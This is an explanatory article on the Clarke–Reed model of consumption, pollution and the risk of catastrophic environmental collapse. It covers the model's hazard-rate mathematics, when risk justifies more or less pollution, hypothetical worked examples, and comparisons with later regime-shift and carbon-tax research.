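# The Clarke–Reed model of consumption, pollution and catastrophic collapse

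## What problem did Clarke and Reed set out to solve?

The Clarke–Reed model is a mathematical model in environmental economics. It describes a society whose consumption creates pollution, which may cause the environment to collapse permanently at an unpredictable time. In *Consumption/pollution tradeoffs in an environment vulnerable to pollution-related catastrophic collapse*, Clarke and Reed (1994) asked how much such a society should consume and how much pollution it should accept over the long run. They found that a risk of collapse can justify either more pollution or less, depending on how strongly pollution affects the risk and how bad life would be after a collapse.

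Clarke and Reed wanted to know whether the risk of catastrophic collapse makes it best to allow more pollution or less. They did not try to find the right level for any particular pollutant.

Clarke worked at La Trobe University in Australia, and William Reed in the mathematics and statistics department of the University of Victoria in Canada. Their article appeared in the *Journal of Economic Dynamics and Control* in September 1994. Reed's department had issued a version as a technical report in 1990, under almost the same title and with the authors' names in the opposite order. In 1992 Reed and Echavarría Heras summarised that report in *The Conservation and Exploitation of Vulnerable Resources*, alongside Reed's related work on forests and fisheries. The equations and results given here come from that summary, so strictly speaking they belong to the 1990 version.

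The 1992 and 1994 versions may differ in how they value the future after collapse. *Optimal behavior under irreversibility risk and distance to the irreversibility thresholds* (Boucekkine, Ruan and Zou, 2024) describes the 1994 article as giving it a value of zero. In the 1992 summary, society receives a fixed and very low level of utility forever. The two may differ only in where they set zero on the utility scale, since adding the same constant to utility before and after collapse does not change which policy is best.

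### The planner's problem without risk

Economists usually pose this kind of question as the problem of a planner, an imaginary decision-maker who sets consumption for the whole society at every date. The planner wants to maximize total utility over time, where utility is a number for how well off people are.

Models of this sort for pollution date from the early 1970s. Keeler, Spence and Zeckhauser (1971), in *The Optimal Control of Pollution*, defined pollution very broadly, as any physical substance that reduces people's capacity to enjoy life, and counted garbage, DDT and radiation among their examples. Tahvonen and Withagen (1996) trace the economics of accumulating pollution to that paper and to C. G. Plourde's *A model of waste accumulation and disposal* (1972). The version that Clarke and Reed built on is the one in B. A. Forster's *Optimal consumption planning in a polluted environment*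 (1973). It has one equation of motion:

dP/dt = Z(C) − F(P)

Here P is the pollution stock, the amount present at a given time, dP/dt is its rate of change, and C is consumption. Z(C) is the rate at which consumption creates pollution, and F(P) is the rate at which natural processes remove it. In Forster's model, F rises with P, but each extra unit of pollution increases the removal rate by less than the one before.

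Utility, written U(C, P), rises with consumption C and falls with pollution P. Each extra unit of consumption adds less utility than the one before, and each extra unit of pollution does more harm.

The planner also discounts, which means giving less weight to utility the later it comes. Utility t years from now carries the weight e^(−δt), where δ is the discount rate. At a discount rate of 2 percent a year, utility 50 years away counts for about 37 percent of what it would count for today, and utility a century away for about 14 percent. The planner then chooses the path of consumption that maximises

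∫₀^∞ e^(−δt) U(C, P) dt

subject to the equation for the stock.

What makes this more than a matter of balancing today's pleasure against today's dirt is that pollution lingers. Economists call the resulting charge on the future the user cost: the future loss, in units of utility, from adding one more unit of pollution today. Suppose society has reached a steady state, where pollution creation and decay are equal and nothing changes from year to year. An extra unit of pollution then does harm at the rate −U_P (the utility lost per year from one more unit of P). The extra unit also shrinks over time at the rate F′(P), the slope of the decay function, while discounting shrinks the importance of whatever harm remains. Adding up the harm over all future dates gives

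user cost = −U_P / (δ + F′(P))

In a hypothetical example, a unit of pollution reduces utility by one unit a year, the discount rate is 2 percent and the extra pollution decays at 3 percent a year. The user cost is then 1/(0.02 + 0.03), or 20. If the planner cared less about the future and used a discount rate of 7 percent, the user cost would be 10.

At the best steady state, the utility from a little more consumption equals the user cost of the pollution it creates. In symbols, U_C = Z′(C) × user cost, and Z(C) = F(P), which keeps the pollution stock constant. These equations do not include the possibility of collapse. The environment keeps removing pollution however high it climbs, so a planner who has polluted too much can always consume less and wait for the stock to fall.

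### An unknown threshold as a hazard rate

Real environments do not always work like that. Reed and Echavarría Heras give two examples. Burning fossil fuels may raise greenhouse gases to concentrations that change the climate irreversibly. A river normally cleans itself because bacteria in the water break down organic waste, but some toxic substances kill the bacteria. Enough of these substances can leave a river biologically dead and unable to recover.

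Forster had already partly done this in *Optimal pollution control with a nonconstant exponential rate of decay* (1975), where nature's ability to absorb pollution drops sharply once pollution passes a certain level. A planner who knows that level can at least decide whether to stay below it, but usually nobody knows it. The river's managers may be sure that some load of poison would kill the river without having a good idea how much.

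Clarke and Reed dealt with this ignorance by replacing the threshold with a probability. They assumed that at every moment there is some chance of collapse, which depends on the pollution stock at that moment. They expressed this chance as a hazard rate, ψ, which is the chance of collapse per unit of time, given that no collapse has yet happened. The rate includes this condition because an environment can only be lost once. If ψ is 0.013 per year, an environment that is intact today has a roughly 1.3 percent chance of collapsing within the next year.

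The hazard rate determines the survival probability S(t), the chance that no collapse has happened by time t. During a short interval dt, a fraction ψ dt of the remaining probability disappears, so S falls at the rate ψS. Starting from S(0) = 1, this gives

S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ ψ ds)

The integral is simply the hazard added up from the start until time t.

In *Management of a Forest Stand*, a master's thesis written under Reed's supervision, Apaloo (1988) used a constant annual hazard of 0.013 and a discount rate of 0.02 for a stand of trees that fire might destroy. At that hazard, the stand's chance of surviving 50 years is exp(−0.65), or about 52 percent, and its chance of surviving a century is about 27 percent. Polasky, de Zeeuw and Wagener (2010), in *Optimal Management with Potential Regime Shifts*, note that the average wait for an event with a constant hazard is one divided by the hazard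 rate, which is about 77 years here.

A constant hazard, however small, makes collapse certain eventually, because the sum of hazards grows without limit. If the hazard falls quickly enough, collapse may never happen. Suppose the hazard starts at 0.013 and shrinks continuously at 2 percent a year. Its sum over all future time is then 0.013/0.02, or 0.65, and the environment has a 52 percent chance of lasting forever. Reed and Echavarría Heras explicitly allow for this possibility. In the pollution model, though, a society that settles at a steady state where ψ is above zero faces the same hazard every year and will eventually collapse.

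In the pollution model, the hazard becomes a function of the pollution stock, ψ(P). Clarke and Reed assumed that it never falls as pollution rises and that it is convex, meaning that each further unit of pollution adds at least as much to the hazard as the previous one. These assumptions allow an important special case in which the hazard does not respond to pollution at all. Where ψ rises with P, the hazard is endogenous, because society's choices affect it.

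A hazard rate differs from a hidden threshold, however. If a river had one fixed breaking point and had carried the same load of poison for twenty years, its managers could conclude that the load was safe. Under ψ(P) they could not, because the twenty-first year would be exactly as dangerous as the first. The hazard rate seems to fit better where an outside shock, such as an unusually hot summer, triggers the collapse and a dirtier river is less able to withstand it. Polasky and colleagues describe shocks and disturbances of this kind, which become more likely to tip a system as people run it down. For a threshold that is fixed but unknown, ψ(P) is a simplification, and Reed and Echavarría Heras present it as a simple way to model the problem.

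### From machines to forests and fisheries

The model's mathematics came from a question about machinery. In *Optimal maintenance and sale age for a machine subject to failure* (1971), Morton Kamien and Nancy Schwartz considered how an owner should maintain a machine and when to sell it, given that it may break down first. The problem of managing an environment that yields a flow of benefits until it fails has the same formal structure. So does the problem facing a thief, whose behaviour S. P. Sethi later described using the same method.

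Maureen Cropper brought catastrophe of this kind into environmental economics. In *Regulating Activities with Catastrophic Environmental Effects*, Cropper (1976) defined a catastrophe as an unforeseen event that cuts society's consumption to zero. She studied temporary losses, such as might follow a release of radioactive pollution from a nuclear power plant, and permanent ones, such as might occur if a society inadvertently used up a resource for which it had no substitute. A permanent loss amounts to shortening the planner's time horizon. Polasky and colleagues describe her model as having a threshold at an unknown location, which society is more likely to cross the more it pollutes or depletes resources.

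Reed made such problems in resource management solvable with pencil and paper. Problems involving chance generally call for dynamic programming, which works backwards from the future and often yields only numerical answers. But in these models only the date of collapse is random. Before collapse, the planner has no surprises to react to, and so can decide at the outset what to do at each date if the resource is still intact.

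The planner can therefore multiply each date's benefits by S(t), the chance of being there to enjoy them, as well as by the discount factor. The survival probability becomes another quantity to track, alongside the stock of trees, fish or pollution. Reed tracked it as y = −log S, which is the sum of the hazards so far and grows at the rate ψ. The weight on benefits at time t is then e^(−δt − y). With Apaloo's figures, benefits 50 years away get a weight of about 19 percent, compared with 37 percent from discounting alone. This removes the randomness from the problem, so the planner can use Pontryagin's maximum principle, the standard conditions that the best path must satisfy in a problem without chance.

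Reed first worked on forests. *The effects of risk of fire on the optimal rotation of a forest* (1984) is about when to cut trees that might burn first. For the related problem of thinning, Apaloo showed that when the hazard depends only on the age of the stand, the best policy is the ordinary one with the hazard rate added to the discount rate. The owner thins more heavily and keeps less timber standing, because wood left to grow may be lost before it can be harvested.

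Reed and Echavarría Heras date the method's use in resource management to *Protecting a forest against fire* (1987), in which Reed let the owner spend money to reduce the fire hazard. If the underlying fire risk is constant, the best spending rises throughout the life of the stand, sometimes after an initial period of no spending. In *Optimal investment in the protection of a vulnerable biological resource* (1988), Reed treated protection as capital that owners build up and that wears out. The best plan then begins with a burst of investment, continues with a gradual increase, and ends with a period of no investment before the harvest.

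Clarke and Reed's model is closest to the fishery model in Reed's *Optimal harvesting of a fishery subject to random catastrophic collapse* (1988). Several large fisheries had collapsed suddenly, including those for North Sea herring, California sardine and, most spectacularly, Peruvian anchoveta. Reed supposed that a sparse stock is more likely to collapse than a dense one, so every decision about how much to catch also affects the risk of collapse.

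If there is no risk of collapse, the owner of a fishery should leave fish in the sea up to the point where the return on doing so falls to the discount rate. That return comes from the fish's natural growth and from lower fishing costs, since fish are cheaper to catch when there are more of them. When the stock could collapse, fish left in the sea may be lost before anyone can catch them, so the owner should demand a higher return and keep a smaller stock. But each fish left in the sea also makes collapse a little less likely, which is a reason to keep a larger stock. Reed found that either effect can be the stronger one, depending on how fast the hazard changes with the stock and on how the population grows. If collapse brings a fixed penalty on top of the lost catch, the best stock is larger. In every case, the owner should bring the stock to its best level as fast as possible and keep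 it there.

Clarke and Reed adapted the fishery model to pollution by replacing a valuable stock, fish, with a harmful one, so caution now means keeping the stock low rather than high. They also replaced the owner's revenue with Forster's utility function. After a collapse, society receives a fixed flow of utility, U0, for ever, whereas the owner of a fishery has no more fish to sell. Reed and Echavarría Heras take U0 to be far below zero.

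## When does a risk of collapse justify less pollution?

In the Clarke–Reed model, the environment is intact at time t with probability S, and utility is then U(C, P). With probability 1 − S it has already collapsed, and utility is U0. Expected utility at time t is therefore

S·U + (1 − S)·U0 = U0 + S·(U − U0)

The first term on the right is the same whatever the planner does. Discounted and added up over all time, it comes to U0/δ. The second term is the surplus of life before collapse over life after it, multiplied by the chance of still enjoying that surplus. With S written as e^(−y), the planner's total is

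J = U0/δ + ∫₀^∞ e^(−δt − y) [U(C, P) − U0] dt

The planner can ignore the constant U0/δ and maximise the integral, subject to Forster's equation for the pollution stock and to dy/dt = ψ(P), with y = 0 at the start. Reed and Echavarría Heras derive the same expression for J in more steps, by averaging over every possible date of collapse.

### The prices of pollution and of risk

Economists solve this kind of problem by attaching a shadow price to each quantity that carries over from one moment to the next. The shadow price is how much the best achievable total would change if there were slightly more of that quantity. Here those quantities are the pollution stock P and the accumulated hazard y, and more of either makes society worse off.

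The price of pollution is the user cost, written m. Reed and Echavarría Heras prove that the price of accumulated hazard, written L, equals the value of an intact environment minus the value of a collapsed one, which is what society would lose if the environment collapsed now. If accumulated hazard, y, rises by 0.01, the chance that the environment is still intact at any given later date falls by about 1 percent, so society loses about 1 percent of the surplus it could have expected.

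Both prices are conditional on the environment being intact when the planner applies them. Reed and Echavarría Heras prefer conditional prices because they are closer to the usual meaning of a shadow price. An unconditional price would be lower because it would account for the possibility that collapse had already made the extra unit irrelevant.

At each moment the planner chooses consumption to maximise

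(U − U0) − m·[Z(C) − F(P)] − L·ψ(P)

This is the current surplus minus a term for added pollution and a term for the risk of collapse. At the margin, an extra unit of consumption adds U_C to the surplus and Z′(C) to the flow of pollution, so the best level of consumption satisfies U_C = m·Z′(C). This is the same condition as without risk, except that the risk changes the size of m.

Putting the pollution model into the general equations that Reed and Echavarría Heras give for shadow prices produces

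dL/dt = (δ + ψ)L − (U − U0)

dm/dt = (δ + ψ + F′(P))m + U_P − ψ′(P)L

In a steady state neither price changes, so

L = (U − U0) / (δ + ψ)

m = [−U_P + ψ′(P)L] / (δ + ψ + F′(P))

In the formula for m, an extra unit of pollution does ordinary harm at the rate −U_P. It also raises the hazard by ψ′, which adds ψ′L a year to expected losses from collapse. Both harms count for less over time because the pollution decays (F′), the planner discounts the future (δ), and the environment may already have collapsed (ψ).

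Without risk, the user cost was −U_P/(δ + F′). Risk adds ψ′L to the numerator and ψ to the denominator. The ψ term is the discounting effect, which lowers the user cost of polluting today by making the future count for less. The ψ′L term is the risk-reduction effect, which raises the user cost. Whether society should pollute more or less depends on which effect is larger.

### A hazard that pollution cannot change

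If the hazard is the same at every level of pollution, ψ′ is zero and the risk-reduction effect disappears, leaving only the discounting effect. At the old steady state, the user cost is now too low to hold consumption where it was, so consumption rises and pollution rises with it. The best levels of both are therefore higher than they would be without risk, and the user cost is lower. This is the first of the two results that Reed and Echavarría Heras report from the 1990 version of the model.

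They call the result "at first somewhat surprising", but the same reasoning applies to saving for retirement. A person who may not live to retire has less reason to save, unless saving would help them live longer.

The model also implies that the severity of collapse makes no difference, which is harder to accept. U0 affects the user cost only through L, and with a constant hazard the planner multiplies L by zero. A collapse that lowered living standards slightly would therefore justify the same increase in pollution as one that left people in misery for ever. The mathematics is right if U0 does not depend on how much pollution society leaves behind, because the planner then can't make collapse either less likely or less bad.

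de Zeeuw and Zemel (2012), in *Regime Shifts and Uncertainty in Pollution Control*, obtain the same result from different equations. In their model, emissions bring a benefit that rises more and more slowly, the harm from pollution grows with the square of the stock, and a "doomsday" event reduces all later value to zero. A constant chance of doomsday raises the steady-state stock above its risk-free level.

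### A hazard that rises with pollution

The second result in the 1990 version is that if the hazard rises with pollution (ψ′ > 0) and life after collapse is bad enough, the best levels of consumption and pollution are lower than without risk, and the user cost is higher.

In the earlier example without risk, the user cost was 1/0.05, or 20. A constant hazard of 1 percent a year lowers it to 1/0.06, or about 16.7. To bring it back to 20, the numerator has to rise from 1 to 1.2, so the extra unit of pollution must add 0.2 a year in expected losses from collapse. That 0.2 is the hazard, 0.01, multiplied by the original user cost of 20.

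The same comparison works in general. Write m₀ for the user cost at the risk-free steady state, and work out ψ, ψ′ and L at that same level of consumption and pollution. The risk raises the user cost there, and so calls for less pollution, when

ψ′L > ψm₀

The left side is the expected yearly loss from making collapse more likely. The right side is the expected yearly reduction in pollution harm because of collapse. An extra unit of pollution would cause future harm worth m₀, but each year there is a chance ψ that collapse will cancel the rest of that harm, because utility after a collapse is U0 whatever the pollution stock. If the right side is larger, the planner should pollute more.

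De Zeeuw and Zemel's condition for their doomsday event is the same inequality in different notation. They compare the proportional sensitivity of the hazard with the marginal benefit of emissions divided by the value at stake. At the risk-free steady state, that marginal benefit equals the user cost. In *Pollution control in an uncertain environment* (1998), Tsur and Zemel also discuss this ambiguity and identify the best steady states by comparing each candidate with small departures from it.

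The inequality also shows why the second result needs a condition on U0. As U0 falls, L grows without limit while m₀ stays the same. A low enough U0 therefore justifies less pollution, however weakly the hazard rises with pollution at the risk-free steady state. But if collapse is only mildly bad, even a hazard that clearly rises with pollution can justify polluting more.

The test is local. It gives the direction to move from the risk-free steady state, but finding how far to move requires solving the full equations. If those equations have several solutions, the direction alone may not be enough to identify the best one.

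### A worked example

The following example is hypothetical and does not come from Clarke and Reed. Let utility be

U = ln C − 0.00625P²

Each unit of consumption creates one unit of pollution, so Z = C. Pollution decays at 8 percent a year, so F = 0.08P. The discount rate is 2 percent.

In a steady state C = 0.08P, so the extra utility per unit of consumption, 1/C, is 12.5/P. Without risk, the user cost is 0.0125P/(0.02 + 0.08), or 0.125P. The two are equal when P² = 100, so the best pollution stock is 10. Consumption is then 0.8, the user cost is 1.25 and utility is about −0.85.

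Adding a constant hazard of 0.01 raises the denominator from 0.10 to 0.11, so P² becomes 110 and the best stock rises to about 10.5. The best stock would be the same for any value of U0.

If the hazard is instead ψ = 0.0001P², it is still 0.01 at P = 10, but each further unit of pollution now raises it by about 0.002. The best policy depends on U0, as the table shows.

| Case | Pollution stock | Consumption | User cost | Hazard per year |
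|---|---|---|---|---|
| No risk | 10.0 | 0.80 | 1.25 | 0 |
| Constant hazard, any U0 | 10.5 | 0.84 | 1.19 | 1.0% |
| Rising hazard, U0 = −0.9 | 10.4 | 0.83 | 1.20 | 1.1% |
| Rising hazard, U0 = −4 | 5.8 | 0.46 | 2.15 | 0.3% |

At P = 10, ψm₀ is 0.01 × 1.25, or 0.0125, and ψ′ is 0.002. By the local test, the risk of collapse therefore justifies less pollution only if L exceeds 6.25. L is the gap between current utility and U0, divided by 0.03, so the gap has to exceed 0.1875, which means U0 must be below about −1.04.

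These numbers are easier to judge as losses of consumption. Falling from −0.85 to −0.9 is as bad as losing about 5 percent of consumption for ever, with pollution unchanged. Falling to −1.04 is like losing about 17 percent, and falling to −4 is like losing about 96 percent. In this example, a collapse equivalent to permanently losing a fifth of consumption would be enough to justify caution, even though it is far from the end of civilisation. That figure depends on the invented numbers and should not be applied to any real pollutant.

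With the rising hazard, the equations also have a solution at very high pollution, near P = 70 when U0 is −0.9 and near P = 103 when it is −4. Utility is about −29 at the first and −64 at the second, so people would be far better off after a collapse than before it. De Zeeuw and Zemel notice the same thing in their doomsday model, where the catastrophe becomes desirable once pollution is high enough to make the value of carrying on negative. The table omits these solutions because they don't describe a society that wants to protect its environment.

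### Small risks and unavoidable ones

Dividing the local test by ψ and L puts it in another form:

ψ′/ψ > m₀/L

The left side is the proportion by which one more unit of pollution raises the hazard. The absolute size of the hazard matters only through L. Even a very small risk can therefore justify less pollution, if pollution raises that risk by a large proportion.

If the hazard in the example were ten times smaller at every level of pollution, the switch would move only from −1.04 to −0.98. The amount of caution would change much more. With U0 at −4, the best stock would rise from 5.8 to about 9.0. A smaller hazard therefore mostly weakens the case for changing policy, without reversing the direction of the change.

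A large risk that society cannot avoid has the opposite effect. Suppose something other than pollution, such as a volcanic eruption, also has a constant chance of causing the same collapse. This raises ψ without changing ψ′, and it lowers L because an intact environment is now worth less. With U0 at −4, a background hazard above roughly 5 percent a year would reverse the answer in the example. The planner would then do better to pollute more than in a world without risk, even though pollution would still make collapse more likely and collapse would still be terrible.

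Boucekkine and colleagues seem to have this in mind when they credit Clarke and Reed with the point that caution isn't justified just because the hazard depends on pollution. People must also be able to avoid the collapse. If they are convinced it is coming anyway, they may see little reason to pollute less. Clarke and Reed call their subject an "avoidable risk" of catastrophe. In their model, a risk can be more or less avoidable, and the ratio ψ′/ψ is a reasonable measure of how avoidable it is.

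### What polluters should pay

So far a planner has set consumption directly. In a market, people and firms decide how much to consume, and each bears only a tiny part of the harm their pollution does. The standard remedy is a Pigouvian tax, which charges polluters for the harm they impose on others. In this model the right charge for a unit of pollution is the user cost, which Reed and Echavarría Heras describe as a cost to charge to polluters. The 1990 version compared these charges with and without risk for societies that had not yet reached their steady state. Before that point, the charge may change from year to year.

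To convert the user cost from utility into money, a government would divide it by the utility of an extra dollar, which the model does not supply. If that value is held fixed, a constant hazard of 1 percent a year would lower the tax in the example by about 5 percent. The rising hazard with U0 at −4 would raise it by about 72 percent. About two thirds of the higher tax would reflect the added risk of collapse, and the rest would reflect ordinary harm.

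An untaxed market gets the balance between the two effects wrong. In *Endogenous discounting and climate policy*, Tsur and Zemel (2008) point out that the hazard of abrupt climate change increases the discount rate and makes it depend on climate policy. They find that a competitive economy ignores this dependence on policy, because the risk is a public bad, which everyone shares and no single emitter noticeably changes. People would still have reason to discount a future they might not enjoy. The discounting effect would then operate without the risk-reduction effect, so the danger could make society less careful when it ought to do the opposite.

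Later work on carbon taxes also separates ordinary damage from the risk of catastrophe. In *Abrupt positive feedback and the social cost of carbon* (2014), van der Ploeg finds that the best carbon tax needs an extra component, which grows with the sensitivity of the hazard to temperature or to the stock of carbon in the atmosphere. This component plays the same role as ψ′L. Van der Ploeg and Aart de Zeeuw estimate it in a 2014 column for VoxEU. In one of their cases, the best price is $71 per ton of carbon dioxide: $6 for ordinary damage, $52 for making a climate tipping point more likely, and $14 for what they call raising the stakes (the parts do not add up exactly because of rounding). Clarke and Reed's user cost has no counterpart to the $14, since extra pollution in their model cannot make life after collapse worse.

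That difference probably explains why van der Ploeg concludes that a constant hazard requires no correction to the usual tax, whereas in the Clarke–Reed model it lowers the tax. Van der Ploeg studies a sudden release of greenhouse gases, after which people would go on suffering from earlier emissions. In the Clarke–Reed model, a constant risk lowers the tax because collapse ends the harm from past pollution along with everything else.

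## Do the results depend on what collapse is like?

After many environmental disasters, people go on living beside the lake or under the atmosphere that they polluted, and the pollution may hurt them more than before. De Zeeuw and Zemel argue that the ambiguity in Clarke and Reed's results comes from leaving this out. If collapse is an end state whose value does not depend on pollution, a risk of collapse can justify polluting more. In de Zeeuw and Zemel's model, where people keep living with their old pollution, the risk always justifies polluting less.

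### Pollution that outlasts the disaster

Their alternative to collapse is a regime shift, a sudden, lasting change after which people can still act. Emissions E bring society a benefit of βE − E²/2 a year, the pollution stock P decays at the rate α, and pollution does harm of γP²/2 a year. The shift permanently raises γ from γ1 to γ2 but doesn't change the stock, so the same pollution suddenly does more harm.

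When no shift can happen, or none can happen any more, the best steady-state stock is

P = β(δ + α) / [γ + α(δ + α)]

The best steady-state pollution stock is smaller with γ2, the value after the shift, than it would be if γ1 lasted forever. De Zeeuw and Zemel prove that under a constant hazard, the best steady-state stock before the shift lies between those two levels. Society pollutes less than it would without the risk, but more than it will after the shift. The higher the hazard, the closer the best stock before the shift is to the lower level.

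The user cost explains why. In the general equations of Reed and Echavarría Heras, the payoff at the moment of collapse may depend on the stock, and they replace it with a constant, U0/δ, only when they turn to pollution. Keeping the dependence adds one term to the steady-state user cost:

m = [−U_P + ψ′L + ψm₂] / (δ + ψ + F′(P))

Here L is still what society would lose if the shift happened now. The new quantity, m₂, is the user cost immediately after the shift, meaning the future loss from entering the new regime with one more unit of pollution. The local test for whether the risk justifies less pollution becomes

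ψ′L > ψ(m₀ − m₂)

where m₀ is the user cost without risk. With a fixed U0, m₂ is zero and the test is the same as before. In de Zeeuw and Zemel's model m₂ is larger than m₀, because inherited pollution does more harm after the shift. The right side is then negative, so the risk calls for less pollution even if pollution has no effect on the hazard.

In a hypothetical example, β is 1, the discount rate is 2 percent, the decay rate is 8 percent, and the shift raises γ from 0.002 to 0.012. The best stock is 10 if no shift can happen and 5 after a shift. At a stock of 10, the user cost is 0.20 without risk and 0.86 just after the shift. The table compares this shift with a collapse that fixes utility at zero for ever. Utility at the risk-free steady state is 0.38.

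| Hazard per year | Best stock if collapse fixes utility at zero | Best stock if the shift makes pollution six times as harmful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Constant, 1% | 10.2 | 9.4 |
| Constant, 10% | 11.1 | 7.2 |
| Rising, 0.0001P² | 8.0 | 8.2 |

Under a constant hazard, the two kinds of disaster have opposite effects on policy, and a higher hazard widens the difference. Under the rising hazard, which is 1 percent at a stock of 10, both justify almost the same caution. What collapse is like therefore matters most when pollution has little influence on the risk. It also matters when collapse is mild. If utility after collapse were 0.36 instead of zero, the rising hazard would justify slightly more pollution than would be justified with no risk.

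*The Geoengineering Put* (Hartzmark and Shue, 2026) models a risk of the same type in solar geoengineering, which cools the planet by reflecting sunlight but leaves the carbon in the air. The paper assumes a constant 0.5 percent chance each year that such a programme stops for good. Temperatures would then jump to the level that the accumulated carbon implies, and productivity would fall permanently, by 12.5 percent if carbon dioxide had reached 800 parts per million and by less at lower concentrations. Emissions do not affect the 0.5 percent chance, but they increase the loss if the programme stops. At high enough concentrations, an extra unit of carbon therefore does more expected harm than it would in a world without geoengineering. At today's concentration, the prospect of geoengineering instead lowers the social cost of carbon by about 3.4 percent.

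### Polluting less before the shift than after it

When the hazard rises with pollution, de Zeeuw and Zemel find that society should be even more careful. If the hazard rises steeply enough, the best pollution stock is lower before the shift than after it, because society can still reduce the chance of the shift.

This happens if, at the stock that is best after the shift,

ψ′ > 2(δ + ψ)/P

In proportional terms, the condition requires a 1 percent increase in pollution to raise the hazard by more than 2(1 + δ/ψ) percent. With a discount rate δ of 2 percent and a hazard ψ of 1 percent, the hazard must rise by more than 6 percent. A hazard that grows with the square of pollution rises by only about 2 percent, so it can never meet the condition. The result seems to apply mainly to hazards that rise very sharply over a narrow range of pollution, almost like a threshold.

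The same before-and-after difference appears in tax policy. In *Optimal Green Shift, R&D-Generated Growth, and the Risk of Environmental Disaster*, Palokangas (2025) derives a two-part tax on carbon energy. One part is precautionary, and the government drops it once the disaster has happened.

His disaster differs slightly from de Zeeuw and Zemel's because it multiplies all later utility by a constant below one, which also shrinks the utility cost of inherited pollution. If the constant is 0.7, m₂ is 0.7 times m₀, and by the test above, a fixed chance of such a disaster would still favour slightly more pollution. So de Zeeuw and Zemel's result requires both that people survive and that an extra unit of pollution hurts the survivors at least as much as it would have hurt people had there been no disaster.

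### Is "doomsday" a fair description?

De Zeeuw and Zemel list Clarke and Reed among those who study a "doomsday event", in which all economic activity stops and the value of the future is zero. This description does not fit the version that Reed and Echavarría Heras summarise, in which society continues to receive U0, which is far below zero.

The criticism still holds after the correction. An extra unit of pollution lowers the value of an intact environment by the user cost but does not change the value of a collapsed one, whether that is zero or U0/δ. The loss from collapse therefore shrinks as pollution rises. In the example, each further unit of pollution at a stock of 10 reduces the loss from a doomsday collapse by 0.20, and a lower U0 would not change that figure. With de Zeeuw and Zemel's shift, each further unit increases the loss by about 0.66, because it lowers the value by 0.86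 after the shift and only 0.20 before.

De Zeeuw and Zemel's point holds in full only for a constant hazard. Under a rising hazard, U0 still matters, and a low enough value justifies less pollution. Setting the value of doomsday at zero rules out this adjustment, so their comparison makes the original model look less cautious than it can be.

They also consider the worst possible shift, by letting γ2 grow without limit. The best stock before the shift then falls to zero, even if the hazard is constant. A society with no pollution would be left with a value of zero after the shift, exactly as in a doomsday, but any pollution at all would make its position far worse, so it keeps none. An infinite γ2 is hard to take literally, but it shows why the two catastrophes lead to different results. They are equally bad for a clean society, but only the shift is worse for a polluted one.

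### Losing the stock or losing its growth

Polasky and colleagues make a similar distinction for fisheries, between a collapse that wipes out the fish and a shift that leaves them alive but makes them grow more slowly. In one illustration, the shift cuts the largest stock the sea can support by a quarter. They solve each case with a fixed hazard and with one that rises as the stock falls.

| What happens | Fixed hazard | Hazard that rises as the stock falls |
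|---|---|---|
| The stock collapses | Harvest more | Either direction |
| Growth slows, stock survives | No change | Harvest less |

The top row has the same pattern as Clarke and Reed's results. In the bottom row, there is never a case for extra harvesting, but with a fixed hazard there is no case for caution either, unlike in de Zeeuw and Zemel's model.

The difference comes from an assumption about prices. In this fishery the price of fish and the cost of catching them never change, and the owner can harvest as fast as they like. When growth slows, the owner immediately sells the surplus fish at the usual price. A fish left in the sea is worth the same before and after the shift, so a fixed hazard gives no reason to keep more fish or fewer. In the test, m₂ equals m₀. Polluters can't immediately get rid of surplus pollution. They have to wait for it to decay, and it does more harm while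 they wait.

If the fish stock grows logistically at a rate of 1, using the form of growth in Polasky and colleagues' illustration, and the discount rate is 5 percent, the owner should keep 47.5 percent of the largest stock the sea can support. A 5 percent yearly chance of collapse lowers that to 45 percent, while the same chance of slower growth leaves it unchanged. Polasky and colleagues expect a shift that also kills part of the stock to give results in between. They also warn that when the hazard depends on the stock, there may be several stable steady states, in which case the best policy depends on where the fishery starts.

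### Thresholds that nobody can see

If collapse happens when pollution crosses a fixed but unknown threshold, as in the river example, a society is safe at any level it has already reached without collapsing.

Tsur and Zemel, in *Accounting for global warming risks* (1996), studied this kind of ignorance and found that it leads to an "equilibrium interval", a range of pollution levels instead of a single best one. Within this range, society should keep pollution where it is. Raising it would risk crossing the threshold, while lowering it would sacrifice consumption without making collapse any less likely. The range cannot extend above the risk-free steady state, because beyond that point the ordinary harm from pollution is reason enough to cut back. The discounting effect also disappears when pollution is constant, since there is then no hazard. This kind of ignorance can therefore justify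 long-run pollution below the risk-free level, but not above it.

In de Zeeuw and Zemel's model, society may do better to cross a threshold even when it knows where the threshold is, because staying below a very low one for ever may be worse than the extra harm beyond it. With the numbers used above, society should stop at a known threshold if it lies between about 2.8 and 10, and cross it if it is lower. In both cases, de Zeeuw and Zemel find that emissions should be lower from the start than they would be without a threshold.

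More uncertainty can justify either more or less caution. Polasky and colleagues report a result by Brozović and Schlenker, who let random shocks as well as pollution push a system over its threshold. As the shocks become more variable, the best policy at first becomes more cautious. Once they are very variable, caution is no longer worthwhile because it hardly reduces the chance of crossing the threshold.

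The choice between a hazard rate and a hidden threshold may depend on how quickly the damage appears. Narain and Fisher (2000), in *The Optimal Control of a Stock Pollutant with Sunk Capital*, defend the hazard rate because the effects of a given stock may appear only after a delay. Twenty years without a collapse at the same level of pollution would then be weak evidence that the level is safe. This argument seems good for slow processes such as the melting of ice sheets, but poor for a lake that responds within a season.

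### Decisions that people cannot undo

Narain and Fisher mainly study a different kind of irreversibility. In Clarke and Reed's model, a society that has polluted too much can consume less and wait for the pollution to decay, and it owns no equipment that it might regret buying. Narain and Fisher give society a fixed income to divide between consumption and abatement capital, equipment for reducing emissions. This capital may be sunk, meaning people cannot turn it back into consumption. The pollution may also decay very slowly, and the equipment can only stop new emissions, not remove existing pollution. A catastrophe permanently reduces utility to zero.

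Narain and Fisher find that sunk capital does not change steady-state investment, even though the money would be wasted if no catastrophe came. In a steady state, people replace equipment as it wears out, so they don't want to turn it back into consumption and it doesn't matter that they can't. In their simulations with a fixed hazard, sunk capital matters only on the way to the steady state, for a society that begins with too much equipment.

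Slow decay of pollution has a larger effect. If the hazard is fixed, society should consume less and invest more when decay is slower, because each unit of pollution does harm for longer. If the hazard rises with pollution, society should still consume less as long as slower decay does not raise the hazard too much. Otherwise it may do better to consume more now, because it is less likely to survive.

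That exception is the discounting effect again, and it is strongest for pollution that lasts, because more of the harm lies in a distant future that society may not reach. In the earlier example of pollution that decayed at 3 percent a year, a constant hazard of 1 percent lowered the user cost by a sixth. If that pollution never decayed, the same hazard would lower it by a third, from 50 to about 33.

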